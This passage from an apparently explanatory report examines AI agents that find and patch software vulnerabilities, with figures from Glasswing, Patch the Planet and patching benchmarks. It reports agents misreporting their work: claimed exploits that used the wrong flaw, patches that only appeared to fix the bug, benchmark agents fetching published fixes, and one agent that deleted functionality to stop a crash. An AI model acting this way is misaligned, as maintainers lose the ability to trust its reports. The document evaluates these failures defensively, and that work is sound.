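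Agents have also ported Bun, a program for running JavaScript, to Rust. Stenberg's objection doesn't apply to such a port if the project adopts it and retires the old code, because every later fix then goes into the only version. The maintainers who know why the old code has its odd-looking lines also remain responsible for the result. But they still have to take on a large body of code that no person wrote line by line, which Aitel doubted any team could do for Linux. For someone choosing between a program and its agent-written rewrite, the language matters less than whether the people who maintain that version are the ones who receive the vulnerability reports.

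Few of these defensive uses of AI make a system smaller. *Core Collapse*, a paper on the Cloud Security Alliance's website, observes that when organisations cannot absorb findings and ship fixes, AI mostly makes them aware of problems sooner. It does not by itself isolate or retire systems. Someone still has to decide that a feature can be removed, and perhaps justify the decision to the one customer who was using it.

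Agents can make that decision easier. The researcher who found the OpenSSH flaw built the program in every way he could think of and had swarms of agents try about 17,600 unusual logins on each build. All the builds behaved the same except the one with musl and without PAM. In the second step of the procedure, an owner can use the same technique to check whether a system behaves differently with a part removed. An agent can run the comparison on a copy, without access to the live system, and the owner can then delete the part by hand. This keeps the term a close to zero on the live system while reducing n.

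## Finding and fixing vulnerabilities with agents

Even after an owner removes unneeded code, the code that remains contains vulnerabilities. Agents now find many of these and write patches for them. The best argument for using agents this way is that attackers can run similar models on the same code, and may search it first if defenders don't. A defender who finds a flaw first can remove it for every user with a single patch. The search is also cheap compared with the value of the software it protects. OpenAI's October run on the Linux kernel, which billions of people depend on, cost about $1.2 million and produced a proposed patch for each of 948 flaws.

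### From a scan to a release

Google's pipeline combines OSS-Fuzz with CodeMender. OSS-Fuzz, which Google launched in 2016, tests open-source programs by fuzzing, which means feeding them malformed inputs until something crashes. CodeMender, a Google DeepMind agent, writes patches.

The pipeline begins with a scan. Kilian and Ingram (2026) report in *From Finding to Fixing* that OSS-Fuzz raises almost no false alarms, since a crash is good evidence of a bug. They write that agents that scan by reading code raise many more, and that running the best models continuously over a large codebase costs more than most projects can afford. But these agents can find flaws that never cause a crash. For example, Anthropic (2026) reports that its Claude models found a way to bypass the login of the chat server Rocket.Chat and gain administrator rights, which a fuzzer watching for crashes would probably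 miss.

The next step is to reproduce each finding by triggering the flaw on an isolated machine. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's kernel run, one group of agents picked out the roughly 7% of the code that ordinary users can reach and that matters for security. A second group found 2,308 possible bugs in that code within 12 hours, and a third triggered 1,724 of them, about three quarters. Even a working demonstration needs checking. In an early run, the agents claimed 200 successful exploits, but human reviewers found that 20 of these used an unknown flaw instead of the assigned one, so patching the assigned flaw would not have stopped them.

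Then someone has to remove duplicates, because one mistake in the code can produce many crashes or exploits. OpenAI's agents wrote 1,169 exploits that gave administrator control, but these involved only 948 distinct flaws. New reports may also repeat ones that other people have already sent. The security firm Trail of Bits considers removing duplicates the easiest part to automate. Its engineers tell maintainers in *Introducing Patch the Planet* that even simple AI tools do it well if they compare the affected lines of code.

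CodeMender writes patches using crash details and the source code. It first has to find the fault, which may be far from the crash. *Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025) describes a case in which the crash report pointed to a buffer overflow, where a program writes past the end of a block of memory, but the actual mistake was in how the program tracked nested elements while reading an XML file. The agent can step through the running program with a debugger, search the code and use several kinds of automatic analysis. Once it has a patch, it compiles the program, confirms that the crash is gone and runs the project's tests. A second model compares the old and new code for unwanted changes in behaviour, and the agent revises the patch if the model finds any. These checks may not be enough to establish that a patch is correct.

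Google's engineers review each patch before the pipeline attaches it to the vulnerability report, though Kilian and Ingram describe this review as temporary. Projects that refuse AI-written code receive no patches. For other projects, the maintainer decides whether to merge the patch and when to release it. CodeMender is therefore a proposing agent, and Google's pipeline does not speed up the last steps, in which distributors package the fix and owners install it. It also covers only memory errors in C and C++.

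In its first six months CodeMender contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects, according to Popa and Flynn. They also used it to add bounds checks to parts of libwebp, an image library that attackers exploited in 2023 to break into iPhones without any action by the user. They write that the checks would have made that flaw unexploitable, along with most other overflows in the same code. Adding bounds checks doesn't require anyone to find the individual flaws, which is close to what Arkin wanted when he asked the industry to remove whole classes of bug.

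DARPA, the US defence research agency, tested automatic repair in its AI Cyber Challenge, a public contest whose final took place in August 2025. Seven teams entered systems that had to find and patch, without human help, flaws that the organisers had planted in real open-source code. By DARPA's account, the systems found 54 planted vulnerabilities and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 vulnerabilities that the organisers had not planted and supplied patches for 11 of them. The contest showed that systems could find and patch flaws unattended at a low cost, but it could not test whether maintainers would accept the patches, because a patch scored if it stopped the demonstrated attack and the program still passed its tests.

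### What the programmes have fixed

In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model not released to the public, to search their own software for vulnerabilities. Anthropic also used the model to scan open-source projects. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in about a month, and that several said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing the model.

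Outsiders can follow the open-source half on a public dashboard. On 2 November it gave these totals for Mythos Preview and Anthropic's other models:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched in the project's own code | 629 |

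Only 1,862 of the 5,087 reports came from the 6,009 findings that the security firms had confirmed. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 straight to maintainers without outside review. That leaves over 4,000 confirmed findings that the programme had not reported through the firms. Some of these will be bugs that others had already reported, but Anthropic acknowledges that many are real and unreported because it lacks the capacity to write them up, and finding those has so far protected nobody.

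Maintainers had patched about 12% of the bugs reported to them. In May, Anthropic reported that serious bugs took an average of two weeks to patch, but that average could include only patched bugs, which at the time were 75 of the 530 serious ones reported. Anthropic attributed the low number of patches partly to the 90 days that maintainers normally get before publication, and partly to patches it had not noticed. It also acknowledged that its reports were adding to the load on an already overloaded system.

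The security company VulnCheck judged the programme much more harshly in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). In it, Patrick Garrity counted 217 fixes, only 15 of them new since early September, while the number of findings had grown by almost 12,000. The 217 are the findings marked "fixed" in Anthropic's disclosure ledger, a public list that gives the status of each finding. Anthropic's 629 covers every reported vulnerability for which the maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) compared the two counts and found that the 629 include the 217.

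Neither of them explains why the other 412 have a different status. However, Garrity's own research suggests that 217 is too low. He found 442 CVEs that credit Anthropic, and developers usually publish a CVE together with a fix. The denominator affects the fix rate more than the numerator does. Garrity's headline figure of 0.6% divides 217 fixes by all 37,966 findings, but maintainers have never heard of most of those findings, so they can't have failed to fix them.

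Cornelißen also replied that neither count includes what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products. That is a good reason not to treat 217 or 629 as Glasswing's total, but outsiders can't work out a better number because they can't see those fixes or tell which ones the partners would have made anyway. Both critics have a stake in the matter, since VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and Cornelißen runs a small AI bug-finding project. His project checks every finding before reporting it, and he says maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 reports.

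Patch the Planet, a programme by OpenAI and Trail of Bits, tries to spare maintainers some of the work by supplying patches. In the first week, Trail of Bits engineers used OpenAI's models to propose 64 changes to 19 projects, and maintainers merged 37 of them. Some of the changes added tests or features instead of fixing vulnerabilities. By late October, Trail of Bits had reported 2,036 potential bugs in 70 codebases. Maintainers had merged fixes for 466 of them, and fixes for another 213 were pending. The programme's tracker listed the other 1,357 only as reported and confirmed.

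That means 23% of the reported bugs were fixed, nearly twice Anthropic's share. Including a patch with the report probably helps, but the projects in Patch the Planet also volunteered, which makes them more likely to respond. The bugs differ too. A large part of the published list concerns Scapy, a tool for building and analysing network packets, and many of those entries describe a malformed packet that stops a capture. Such bugs are worth fixing, but few owners would consider them as serious as a stolen administrator account.

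Commercial software has changed faster. Microsoft fixed 1,093 vulnerabilities in its November release, after more than 1,400 in October, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026). A year earlier it had averaged around 100 a month, and Microsoft credits AI for the increase. Some outlets gave 1,235 for November because they included 142 flaws in the Edge browser, according to the breakdown in IT之家's *同比增 1860.32%：微软 11 月共修复 1235 个漏洞，刷新历年同月修复数纪录* (2026). The monthly figures in the same article stayed below 210 until June and then jumped to 622 in July. Microsoft employs people to review and release its patches, whereas volunteers often handle reports to open-source projects.

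### Where the work piles up

The clearest complaint comes from curl, whose lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has received 45 vulnerability reports from Anthropic. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the project had published 34 of them by early November. Of these, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were real but of low severity. VulnCheck adds that the other nine were still undecided. Curl had therefore rejected about three quarters of the 25 reports it had decided on.

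Curl's rejection rate is compatible with the 94.2% of reviewed findings that Anthropic's outside firms confirmed, because the two rates cover different reports and use different tests. The firms have reviewed only about 17% of all candidates, while curl's reports came through a scanner that Anthropic opened to projects in October and that leaves the review to the maintainers. The firms also count any real bug as valid, even if the maintainer will never fix it because outsiders cannot normally reach the code, whereas Stenberg asks whether the bug is a vulnerability in curl. His test is better for estimating exposure, but curl is among the most thoroughly examined programs in the world, so the rejection rate elsewhere may well be lower.

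Inflated severity ratings also create work for maintainers. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Trail of Bits found that models rate everything critical unless told what counts as serious in the project. Its engineers got the best results from files that point the model to the project's own security documentation. A maintainer has to spend time writing such a file only once, and it can filter out many findings before they reach her.

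False and exaggerated reports waste maintainers' time and so lengthen w, the time a vulnerability stays open, for the real ones. Suppose a project receives 40 reports a month and can handle 30 (the numbers are invented). After six months, 60 reports are waiting, and a new one waits two months for its turn. If half of the 40 are false and somebody filters those out beforehand, 20 arrive each month and there is no queue. A finder who sends everything can therefore leave the project's users more exposed than one who sends less. InfoQ (2026) reported in April that the Anthropic researcher Carlini had several hundred kernel crashes he had not had time to validate and was withholding them from the maintainers. By May, some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down even its confirmed reports because they needed more time to design patches.

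The OpenJS Foundation, which looks after many widely used JavaScript projects, paused all its security operations from 17 September to 6 October. It followed the example of curl, which had announced a break in June called "Summer of Bliss". The foundation monitored its channels for emergencies during the pause and received none. Gascón (2026), who took part in the pause, writes in *Newsletter #017* that unpaid volunteers do most of the triage and patching in the JavaScript ecosystem. The foundation had published 146 CVEs in 2026 by late October, compared with three in all of 2025.

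The direct harm from such a pause is modest. A report that arrived at a random moment in those 19 days waited nine or ten days longer than usual on average. If the break keeps a maintainer from giving up the project, users are much better off. Since 26 October, curl has also accepted reports of low and medium severity only as public issues, according to Cornelißen. This saves the work of handling them in secret, but attackers can read them before a fix exists, so the project needs to judge severity correctly.

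### Would anyone else have found the flaw?

A patch prevents an attack only if somebody would otherwise have used the flaw. Eric Rescorla built *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* around this point. As with Copy Fail, publishing a flaw endangers every owner who has not yet installed the fix. If no attacker would ever have found the flaw, the search has created a danger that did not exist before. The comparison can be written as a condition:

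p × B > D

Finding and publishing a flaw reduces the expected number of incidents only if p × B is greater than D. Here p is the chance that an attacker would have discovered the flaw independently while people still used the affected code, B is the number of incidents expected in that case, and D is the number expected from publication.

Rescorla thought p was probably small, because two people searching a program with a very large number of flaws will rarely find the same one. He also found no clear evidence that the stock of flaws was shrinking, and a stock that barely shrinks is presumably large.

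The replies were mostly empirical. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter followed the operating system OpenBSD for seven and a half years and found that reports of vulnerabilities in its original code did become rarer. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart used a private collection of exploits for unpublished flaws to estimate that outsiders discovered about 5.7% of a given stock of such flaws within a year. *Taking Stock* (2017), by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, put the yearly rate at 15% to 20% for different software, mostly browsers and phones.

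With invented values of B = 10 and D = 1, the condition holds once p exceeds 10%. If the chance of rediscovery is 5.7% a year, it passes 10% within two years, since 1 − 0.943² is about 11%. If it is 15% a year, it passes 10% within the first year. The search can therefore be justified even at the low estimate if the code would otherwise stay in use for several years, as much of the kernel does. The answer depends just as much on D. If most owners update automatically and D falls to 0.2, a p of 2% is enough.

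AI tools have probably raised p considerably. OpenSSH (2026) reported in its August release notes that, in several cases, another researcher independently found a bug that AI tools had already identified. The team concluded that attackers who do not report bugs can probably find them too, and it began releasing fixes more often instead of saving them up. It did not report what share of bugs were found more than once, so we cannot estimate p from these cases. The same bug in dnsmasq, a program that many home routers use, also appears on Anthropic's dashboard and in a list of OpenAI's finds in it-daily's *Tracking down security vulnerabilities*.

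OpenAI's scan of the Linux kernel might give an actual figure for how many of the flaws it found were also found by others, but accounts of it conflict. By the end of the ten days of scanning and analysis, kernel developers had patched 61 privilege escalation flaws and prepared patches for 43 more, and people were discussing another 299 in public. Help Net Security counts all of these among the 948 flaws OpenAI found, and TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* counts the 61 among them. Hackaday took them to be separate bugs that other contributors had dealt with. If the first reading is right, others may have found as many as 403 of the 948, or 43%. But OpenAI had begun to send its own reports, which could account for some of the discussion. The 61 flaws already patched make up 6%, which would still be a lot for ten days.

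The duplicates in Anthropic's ledger are limited evidence that other people are finding the same flaws. VulnCheck's count of duplicates rose from two in September to 1,670 in November, which Garrity attributes to others finding the flaws while reports sat in the queue. A jump that sudden more likely means that Anthropic started labeling duplicates systematically. Some duplicates may also be repeated finds by its own models.

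If a volunteer or another company would have reported a flaw a week later, a programme that finds it first has brought the report forward by only a week, however dangerous the flaw was. Frequent rediscovery by other defenders is therefore a reason for somebody to search the kernel with agents. It is a much weaker reason for a fifth search of the same code, unless that search uses a better model or covers parts the earlier ones didn't.

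Better models keep producing more exploits. OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber produced 24 kernel privilege escalation exploits, according to TechRadar. In July its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, produced 166 for $513,690, according to ENTER.CO's *OpenAI*, and the October model produced 948 for $1,213,430. The price per exploit fell from about $3,100 to about $1,280. These runs show no sign that kernel flaws are running out, but they don't rule it out, since each model could find flaws that the previous one missed. A proper test would run the same model again after the fixes.

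The same pipeline produced fewer such exploits, 21 in 112 hours, on Google's kernelCTF, a version of Linux with a reduced attack surface. OpenAI also spent less there, $32,936 or about $1,570 per exploit, which partly explains the smaller number. The higher cost per exploit suggests that removing features makes an attacker's search somewhat more expensive, though by much less than one might hope.

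AI has raised D as well as p. OpenAI expects that even less capable models may be able to write exploits for disclosed flaws, and attackers can also study the released patch. The finder of the OpenSSH password flaw used agents to discover it, and attackers were exploiting it soon after he published it. Hackaday (2026) reported that CISA put the flaw on the KEV list on 9 November and gave federal agencies three days to patch. The discovery helped owners who updated at once but left other owners worse off in November than in September, unless attackers had already known of the flaw.

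### How few vulnerabilities attackers use

Most vulnerabilities never lead to a known attack. Chris Goettl of the software company Ivanti told Krebs on Security that of some 95,000 CVEs assigned in 2026, CISA had added only 217 (0.23%) to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) list. A few of the 217 may be older CVEs. Microsoft's share is a little higher. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) notes that by October, Microsoft had fixed more than 4,000 vulnerabilities that year and CISA had added 26 Microsoft vulnerabilities to the KEV list. Of the 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic, VulnCheck knows of two that attackers have exploited.

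At the general rate, about two of every 1,000 flaws fixed at random would have ended up on the list. Fixing those two could still matter more than everything else the owner does that year. But the number of fixes is a very poor measure of how much exposure falls, and fixing the 50 flaws that outsiders can reach most easily may achieve more than fixing 1,000 at random.

The low share is limited evidence against fixing flaws. The KEV list contains only exploitation that someone has noticed and CISA has confirmed, and attackers may not exploit a flaw for months. Successful repair also keeps the share low, because a flaw fixed everywhere before anyone attacks it will never appear on the list. Separating these effects would require knowing how many of the fixed flaws attackers would otherwise have exploited.

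The surge in CVEs also leads owners to overestimate their exposure if they multiply this year's count by last year's rate of exploitation. Gascón cites a count of 86,430 by 25 October, 123.3% more than a year earlier. Most of the additional CVEs describe flaws that already existed, so n in the exposure formula, the number of flaws that arise in a year, has not doubled. The average h of the newly catalogued flaws may also be much lower than that of the flaws people used to find.

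Many of the flaws that attackers exploit are in products that the public programmes hardly reach. By Goettl's count, 44% of those exploited in 2026 were in IT management products and edge devices (equipment such as firewalls that sits between a company's network and the internet). Much of this is proprietary, so only the vendor can scan the source code and release a fix. About 40% were in operating systems, browsers and similar software, where owners can fix them by installing updates promptly. Ivanti sells tools for managing updates, so Goettl has an interest in that conclusion, but the breakdown still shows owners where finding more flaws in open-source libraries would help least.

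Fixing vulnerabilities with agents is simpler when a company uses them on its own code, because no volunteer has to accept the patch. If the company also runs the software itself, it can install the fix before telling anyone about the flaw, which brings D close to zero. Anthropic reported that customers of its scanning product Claude Security had patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, and attributed the speed mainly to customers fixing their own code. That is more than three times the number that open-source maintainers had patched from Anthropic's reports by November, although Anthropic did not say how many of the 2,100 were serious. The work still needs people. OpenAI assigned more than 250 employees to a sprint that used its latest models to find and fix flaws in its own systems, according to its *The defender’s window is closing*.

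## Checking that an agent's patch closes the vulnerability

If an agent's patch is wrong, the system stays open to attack while its owner believes the vulnerability is fixed. The quickest test of a patch is to run the proof of concept again and see whether the program still crashes. But a program that no longer crashes on that input may still have the vulnerability, or the patch may have broken functionality that users need.

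### What a crash-stopping patch can get wrong

mruby, a small version of the programming language Ruby, shows how a vulnerability can survive a patch. Its compiler translates a program into simple instructions, which a second component, the virtual machine, carries out. When a function call has 15 or more arguments, the compiler has to pack them into one list. In one kind of assignment it began packing too late, because a condition contained the wrong number. The virtual machine counted 15 arguments, assumed it had a packed list, and treated an ordinary value as the list's address. It then read memory it should not have touched.

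*PatchBench* (Shen, Li et al., 2026) describes the patch that a coding agent wrote for this flaw. The agent added a check that the value was a list at the point in the virtual machine where the program had crashed. This stopped the crash, but the check covered only assignments to part of a string, and a similar assignment to part of an array still read out of bounds. If the first argument happened to be a list, it passed the check and the program continued with the wrong arguments. mruby's developers had instead corrected the condition in the compiler, which removed the cause.

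A patch can also close the vulnerability but break the program. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) gives an example from PHP, a language used to build many websites. PHP's `range()` function builds a list of values between two endpoints. The call `range(9.9, [])` crashed because a faulty condition made the function treat an empty array as text. PHP's maintainers corrected the condition. A more defensive patch leaves the condition alone and, just before the function reads both endpoints as text, raises an error if either is not text.

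Both patches stop the crash and pass the tests PHP already had. But PHP is supposed to accept a number together with a numeric string, as in `range(9.9, '0')`, and the defensive patch rejects that call. Only a test that the maintainers added with their fix reveals the difference. The defensive patch closes the vulnerability but could still harm security indirectly, because an owner whose website breaks after the update may go back to the old, vulnerable version.

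### How often patches only seem to work

 

Le and colleagues, at Northwestern University, collected 112 old security bugs from 84 open-source projects written in C, C++, Go and Rust. They kept only bugs whose original fix came with a new or changed test. An agent received the faulty code, a description of the bug and instructions for building and testing the project. The researchers then built the patched program, ran the proof of concept ten times, ran the project's existing tests, and ran the tests the maintainers had added with the original fix.

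Of the 112 patches written by Claude Opus 4.7, the newest model tested, 101 (90.2%) stopped the crash and 68 (60.7%) also passed the maintainers' tests. The other 33, about a third of those that stopped the crash, only seemed to work. The projects' existing tests did little to distinguish these from the working patches, since 94.6% of all the patches passed those tests.

Le and colleagues found that 44% of the crash-stopping patches from Claude Sonnet 4.0 failed the maintainers' tests. Between that model and Opus 4.7, the share of crashes stopped rose by 12.5 percentage points, and the pass rate on the maintainers' tests rose by 16.9. These increases don't support the paper's claim that the test results improved much more slowly from model to model than the crash results did, though each figure comes from a single run.

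A patch that fails the maintainers' tests may still close the vulnerability, as the defensive PHP patch does. Some tests may also require a detail that another good fix would handle differently. The one-third figure therefore doesn't measure the share of patches that leave a system open to attack.

PatchBench comes closer to measuring that share. Shen and colleagues built 213 tasks from old vulnerabilities in C and C++ code, choosing ones where the correct fix lies outside the functions named in the crash report. For each task, they generated more inputs that trigger the same flaw, and also harmless inputs. A patch solved the task only if it prevented the crash on every input that triggers the flaw, matched a hand-checked reference patch's output on the harmless ones, and passed the project's tests.

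Averaged over 11 agents, 83.1% of patches stopped the original crash but only 45.3% solved the task, so grading by the crash alone inflated the score by a factor of 1.83. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped 97.2% of the original crashes, withstood all the related crashing inputs in 81.7% of tasks, and solved 59.2% of tasks. In roughly one task in six, its patch stopped the original crash but failed on at least one related input.

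The crash test is also a misleading way to choose between agents. The open-source agent OpenHands, running GPT-5, ranked fourth on crashes stopped but eighth on tasks solved.

In the third comparison, people judged every patch. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) covers ten combinations of agent and model on 63 crashes from the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, in which the team had competed. Each agent had up to three attempts per crash and saw the error messages from its failed attempts. The best combinations correctly fixed about 45 of the 63 crashes (71%), and the weakest about 36 (57%). Depending on the combination, 20% to 40% of the patches that passed every automatic check were wrong. In 2025, an older version of Claude Code correctly fixed 33 of the same 63 crashes.

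| Study | Further check | Correct patches, best agent | Wrong among its patches that seemed to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues | Maintainers' tests | 61% | 33% |
| Shen and colleagues | Variant inputs, outputs and project tests | 59% | 39% |
| Team Atlanta | Review by hand | about 71% | about 20% |

The studies' results differ partly because their tasks do. PatchBench selects flaws whose cause is far from the crash, while the contest flaws cover a broad range and were not chosen for difficulty. A human reviewer can also accept a good fix that looks different from the maintainers' own. An owner whose software has ordinary flaws should probably expect a figure closer to Team Atlanta's, at which one in five patches passes every automatic check but is still wrong.

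Team Atlanta sorted 145 incorrect patches by cause of failure, counting some under more than one cause. In 55 cases the patch altered or broke normal behaviour, in 38 it treated only the symptom, and in 28 its check was too weak. In 15 cases the patch relied on a function or data type that the agent had misunderstood, such as a packet length that the attacker controls. In 15 it used the wrong kind of defence. For example, many agents patched a flaw in the logging library Log4j by allowing only a few protocols for remote lookups, when the correct fix was to disable the lookups.

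### Answers the agents could look up

A model may have seen the published fixes for old bugs during training. On an earlier test, SEC-bench, Shen and colleagues found that about 25% of agents' patches were nearly identical to the maintainers'. The share was 11% when the same models received only the relevant code and no tools. For PatchBench, the researchers moved each flaw into a newer version of its project and rewrote the code around it, and nearly all of this copying disappeared.

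Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol stopped 97.3% of the crashes in SEC-bench and 97.2% of those in PatchBench. The benchmarks use different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that an agent doesn't need to remember a fix to stop a crash.

Agents also find answers while they work. Le and colleagues describe one that searched the web and fetched the real fix within its first four actions, another that found a matching earlier fix in the project's history, and a third that read a configuration file pointing to the answer. This invalidates a test score, though looking up a fix can be useful in real work. An agent asked to adapt the published fix for Copy Fail to an older kernel, for example, ought to look it up. A newly found flaw has no fix to look up, so a score that depends on published answers is a poor guide to how an agent will handle it.

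Faults in an evaluation can also lower scores. In one run by Le and colleagues, the agent's tests conflicted with the maintainers' test files in about 32% of cases, which could make the grader reject a correct patch. In another, a hidden safety check inside Claude Code delayed each command by about two minutes because the researchers' system did not recognise the model that the check called.

Based on these findings, Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* suggests asking anyone selling a patching agent whether the grader ran the maintainers' tests or only checked whether the crash still occurred. It also suggests asking whether the agent could reach the internet or the project's history, what instructions it had for building and testing the code, and how the vendor counted timeouts and other technical failures.

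Build and test instructions and a readable proof of concept take little effort to provide, but they help an agent stop crashes more than they help it write correct patches. The instructions raised the share of C and C++ crashes that Claude Sonnet 4.0 stopped from 72% to 92%, and its pass rate on the maintainers' tests from 28% to 36%. For Go projects, the proof of concept raised the share of crashes stopped from 69% to 95% and the pass rate from 42% to 48%.

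### 1Password's study and the dispute about it

In *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), the password manager company 1Password tried to avoid published answers by using recent flaws. The six vulnerabilities it chose, including Copy Fail, all needed changes in several places. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each wrote 540 patches per vulnerability, with guidance that ranged from correct to wrong. The researchers excluded 400 of the 6,480 attempts because the model had apparently looked for the real fix.

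Of the remaining 6,080 patches, 26.0% closed the vulnerability cleanly. Another 20.1% closed it but changed unrelated behaviour, for example by rejecting valid input. The other 53.9% left the vulnerability open, added a new one, or both. CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* gives a success rate of 47%, close to the 46.1% for the first two groups combined.

More than a third of the patches in those two groups were fragile because they blocked the attacker's route to a dangerous operation but left the operation in place. For a flaw in the Java toolkit Spring AI, both models often neutralised certain characters in the user's input, when a correct fix would have swapped the component that evaluates the input for a restricted one. 1Password's *Off-by-1 Labs* reports that 17% of patches fixed the flaw robustly.

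These averages are a poor guide to other vulnerabilities. The thousands of patches covered only six flaws, and 1Password deliberately chose complex ones. It also reports that results varied widely between flaws, and that critics thought its cost limits and default settings might have held the agents back.

The grading is a more serious problem. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile blog post about the August version of the paper, says that the two models graded their own and each other's patches. According to the post, the paper reports that these grades matched the researchers' review only 65.9% of the time.

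The blog's best evidence concerns Copy Fail. The kernel maintainers' first fix contained an off-by-one error (a count that is wrong by one), which they corrected in a later commit. According to flyingpenguin, 248 of the 783 graded Copy Fail patches repeated the error, and the graders noticed it in 24 of those. The count of 248 does not depend on the graders because it came from comparing the code with the corrected fix. If none of the 224 missed patches was already counted as adding a vulnerability, including them would raise the share of patches that add one from the reported 4.5% to about 8%.

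flyingpenguin also reports that the graders passed many patches for a Chrome flaw that had only moved the vulnerability elsewhere. Both errors make the agents look better than they were. The true rate of clean fixes on these six flaws may therefore be below 26%, although nobody can tell by how much from two examples.

1Password updated the research on 26 October, and its summary still gives 26.0% and 53.9%. The figure for correct guidance is less certain. The summary now reports 31% clean fixes with vetted guidance and 15% with wrong guidance, while flyingpenguin quotes 65.0% and 15.2% from the August paper. The summary does not explain the difference, and the two sources may be counting different things. In both, wrong guidance cuts the success rate by at least half, so someone should check a diagnosis before giving it to an agent.

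### Whether people do better

flyingpenguin objects that 1Password compared its 26% with nothing, because it measured no human baseline. The objection applies to most of this research. Le and colleagues admitted a bug only if the maintainers' patch passed every test, so people score 100% by design. Shen and colleagues threw out tasks where the official fix had missed the root cause, which means that some official fixes do.

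*Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (2026), which examines vulnerabilities that needed several patches, provides further evidence that maintainers get fixes wrong. For CVE-2018-7191, the first patch added a check on device names, but a later patch had to correct the check and remove a vulnerability the first patch had introduced. In another case, the complete fix came 18 days late. Because the study covers only vulnerabilities with more than one patch, it can't show how often a first patch fails. It is still unknown whether agents patch vulnerabilities less reliably than maintainers do.

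Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025) provide a human baseline for the narrower question of how often a bug fix adds a new vulnerability. They used SWE-bench, a collection of more than 20,000 reported issues in Python projects, most of them unrelated to security. They ran three security scanners on the files before and after each change and kept a new finding only if at least two scanners flagged the same file. Sajadi then checked these findings by hand.

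Over the full collection, the language model Llama 3.3, which worked without tools and so was not acting as an agent, introduced 135 vulnerabilities, while the projects' developers introduced 12. On a smaller set of 2,294 issues, the developers introduced two. Of the four agents tested on that set, HoneyComb introduced two, AutoCodeRover three, SWE-agent four and OpenHands 44.

The 44 vulnerabilities OpenHands introduced come from only 11 issues. Three of those issues account for 35 of the vulnerabilities, and the other eight account for nine. In one of the three, the agent changed more than 500,000 lines. The other agents' counts are too close to the developers' count of two to show a difference.

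The comparison also favours the developers, because the study compared their final, merged code with the agents' unreviewed output. The agents are also old. OpenHands and AutoCodeRover ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and SWE-agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The study is stronger evidence that an agent can occasionally do a great deal of damage in one change than that current agents add vulnerabilities more often than people do.

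### A checking procedure

The following steps start with the checks that require less effort and end with expert review, because experts' time is the scarcest resource. A patch that fails a step goes back to the agent.

1. Reproduce the flaw. Trigger it in the unpatched program, then run the same input on the patched one. This catches patches that do nothing, and reports of flaws that don't exist. If the flaw depends on timing, one clean run proves little. Suppose a proof of concept works in 5% of attempts. Ten runs on a program that is still vulnerable will all come out clean 60% of the time (0.95^10). It takes 59 runs to bring that below 5%.

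2. Find the root cause, and write it down before reading the patch. *EviRepair* (2026) describes a system that must establish five things before it may write a patch: where the flaw is, how an attacker's input reaches it, how to reproduce it, which inputs to block, and which behaviour to preserve. This step catches patches that treat the symptom, as in mruby. A warning sign is a patch that changes only functions named in the crash report. In SEC-bench, Codex patched such functions in 64% of the cases where the real fix was elsewhere.

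3. Try variants of the attack. This catches patches that block one input and miss its neighbours. *P2Patch* (2026) reports that 41% of runs produced a patch that stopped the first proof of concept and later failed against another input for the same vulnerability. Shen and colleagues used fuzzing that follows the original attack and then branches off. Ten minutes of it yielded a median of 33 new crashing inputs per flaw, against four from ordinary fuzzing. A person should also look for sibling functions that make the same mistake. In the media toolkit GPAC, an agent protected one operation on a table while several related ones depended on the same rule, according to *ContraFix* (2026).

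4. Run tests that the agent did not write and cannot edit. These catch broken features, like the rejected PHP call. Existing tests are rarely enough, and *cve bench*, an account of building a set of 20 patching tasks, notes that many real fixes ship with no tests at all. Its author had a model write them from the advisory, the old code and the fix, then confirmed that each test failed before the fix and passed after it. The owner of a new flaw has no trusted fix to test against, so somebody has to check that the expected results are right.

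5. Compare behaviour on ordinary inputs. Feed the same files or requests to the old and new versions and examine every difference in output. This catches changes that nobody thought to write a test for. In nDPI, a tool for analysing network traffic, an agent prevented an overflow by deleting a whole block of code that extracted information about encrypted connections. When Shen and colleagues left out their comparison of outputs, the share of tasks that agents appeared to solve rose by 8.1 points. They could compare with a correct reference patch. An owner can compare only with the vulnerable version, so some differences will be intended, and each one needs an explanation that follows from the root cause.

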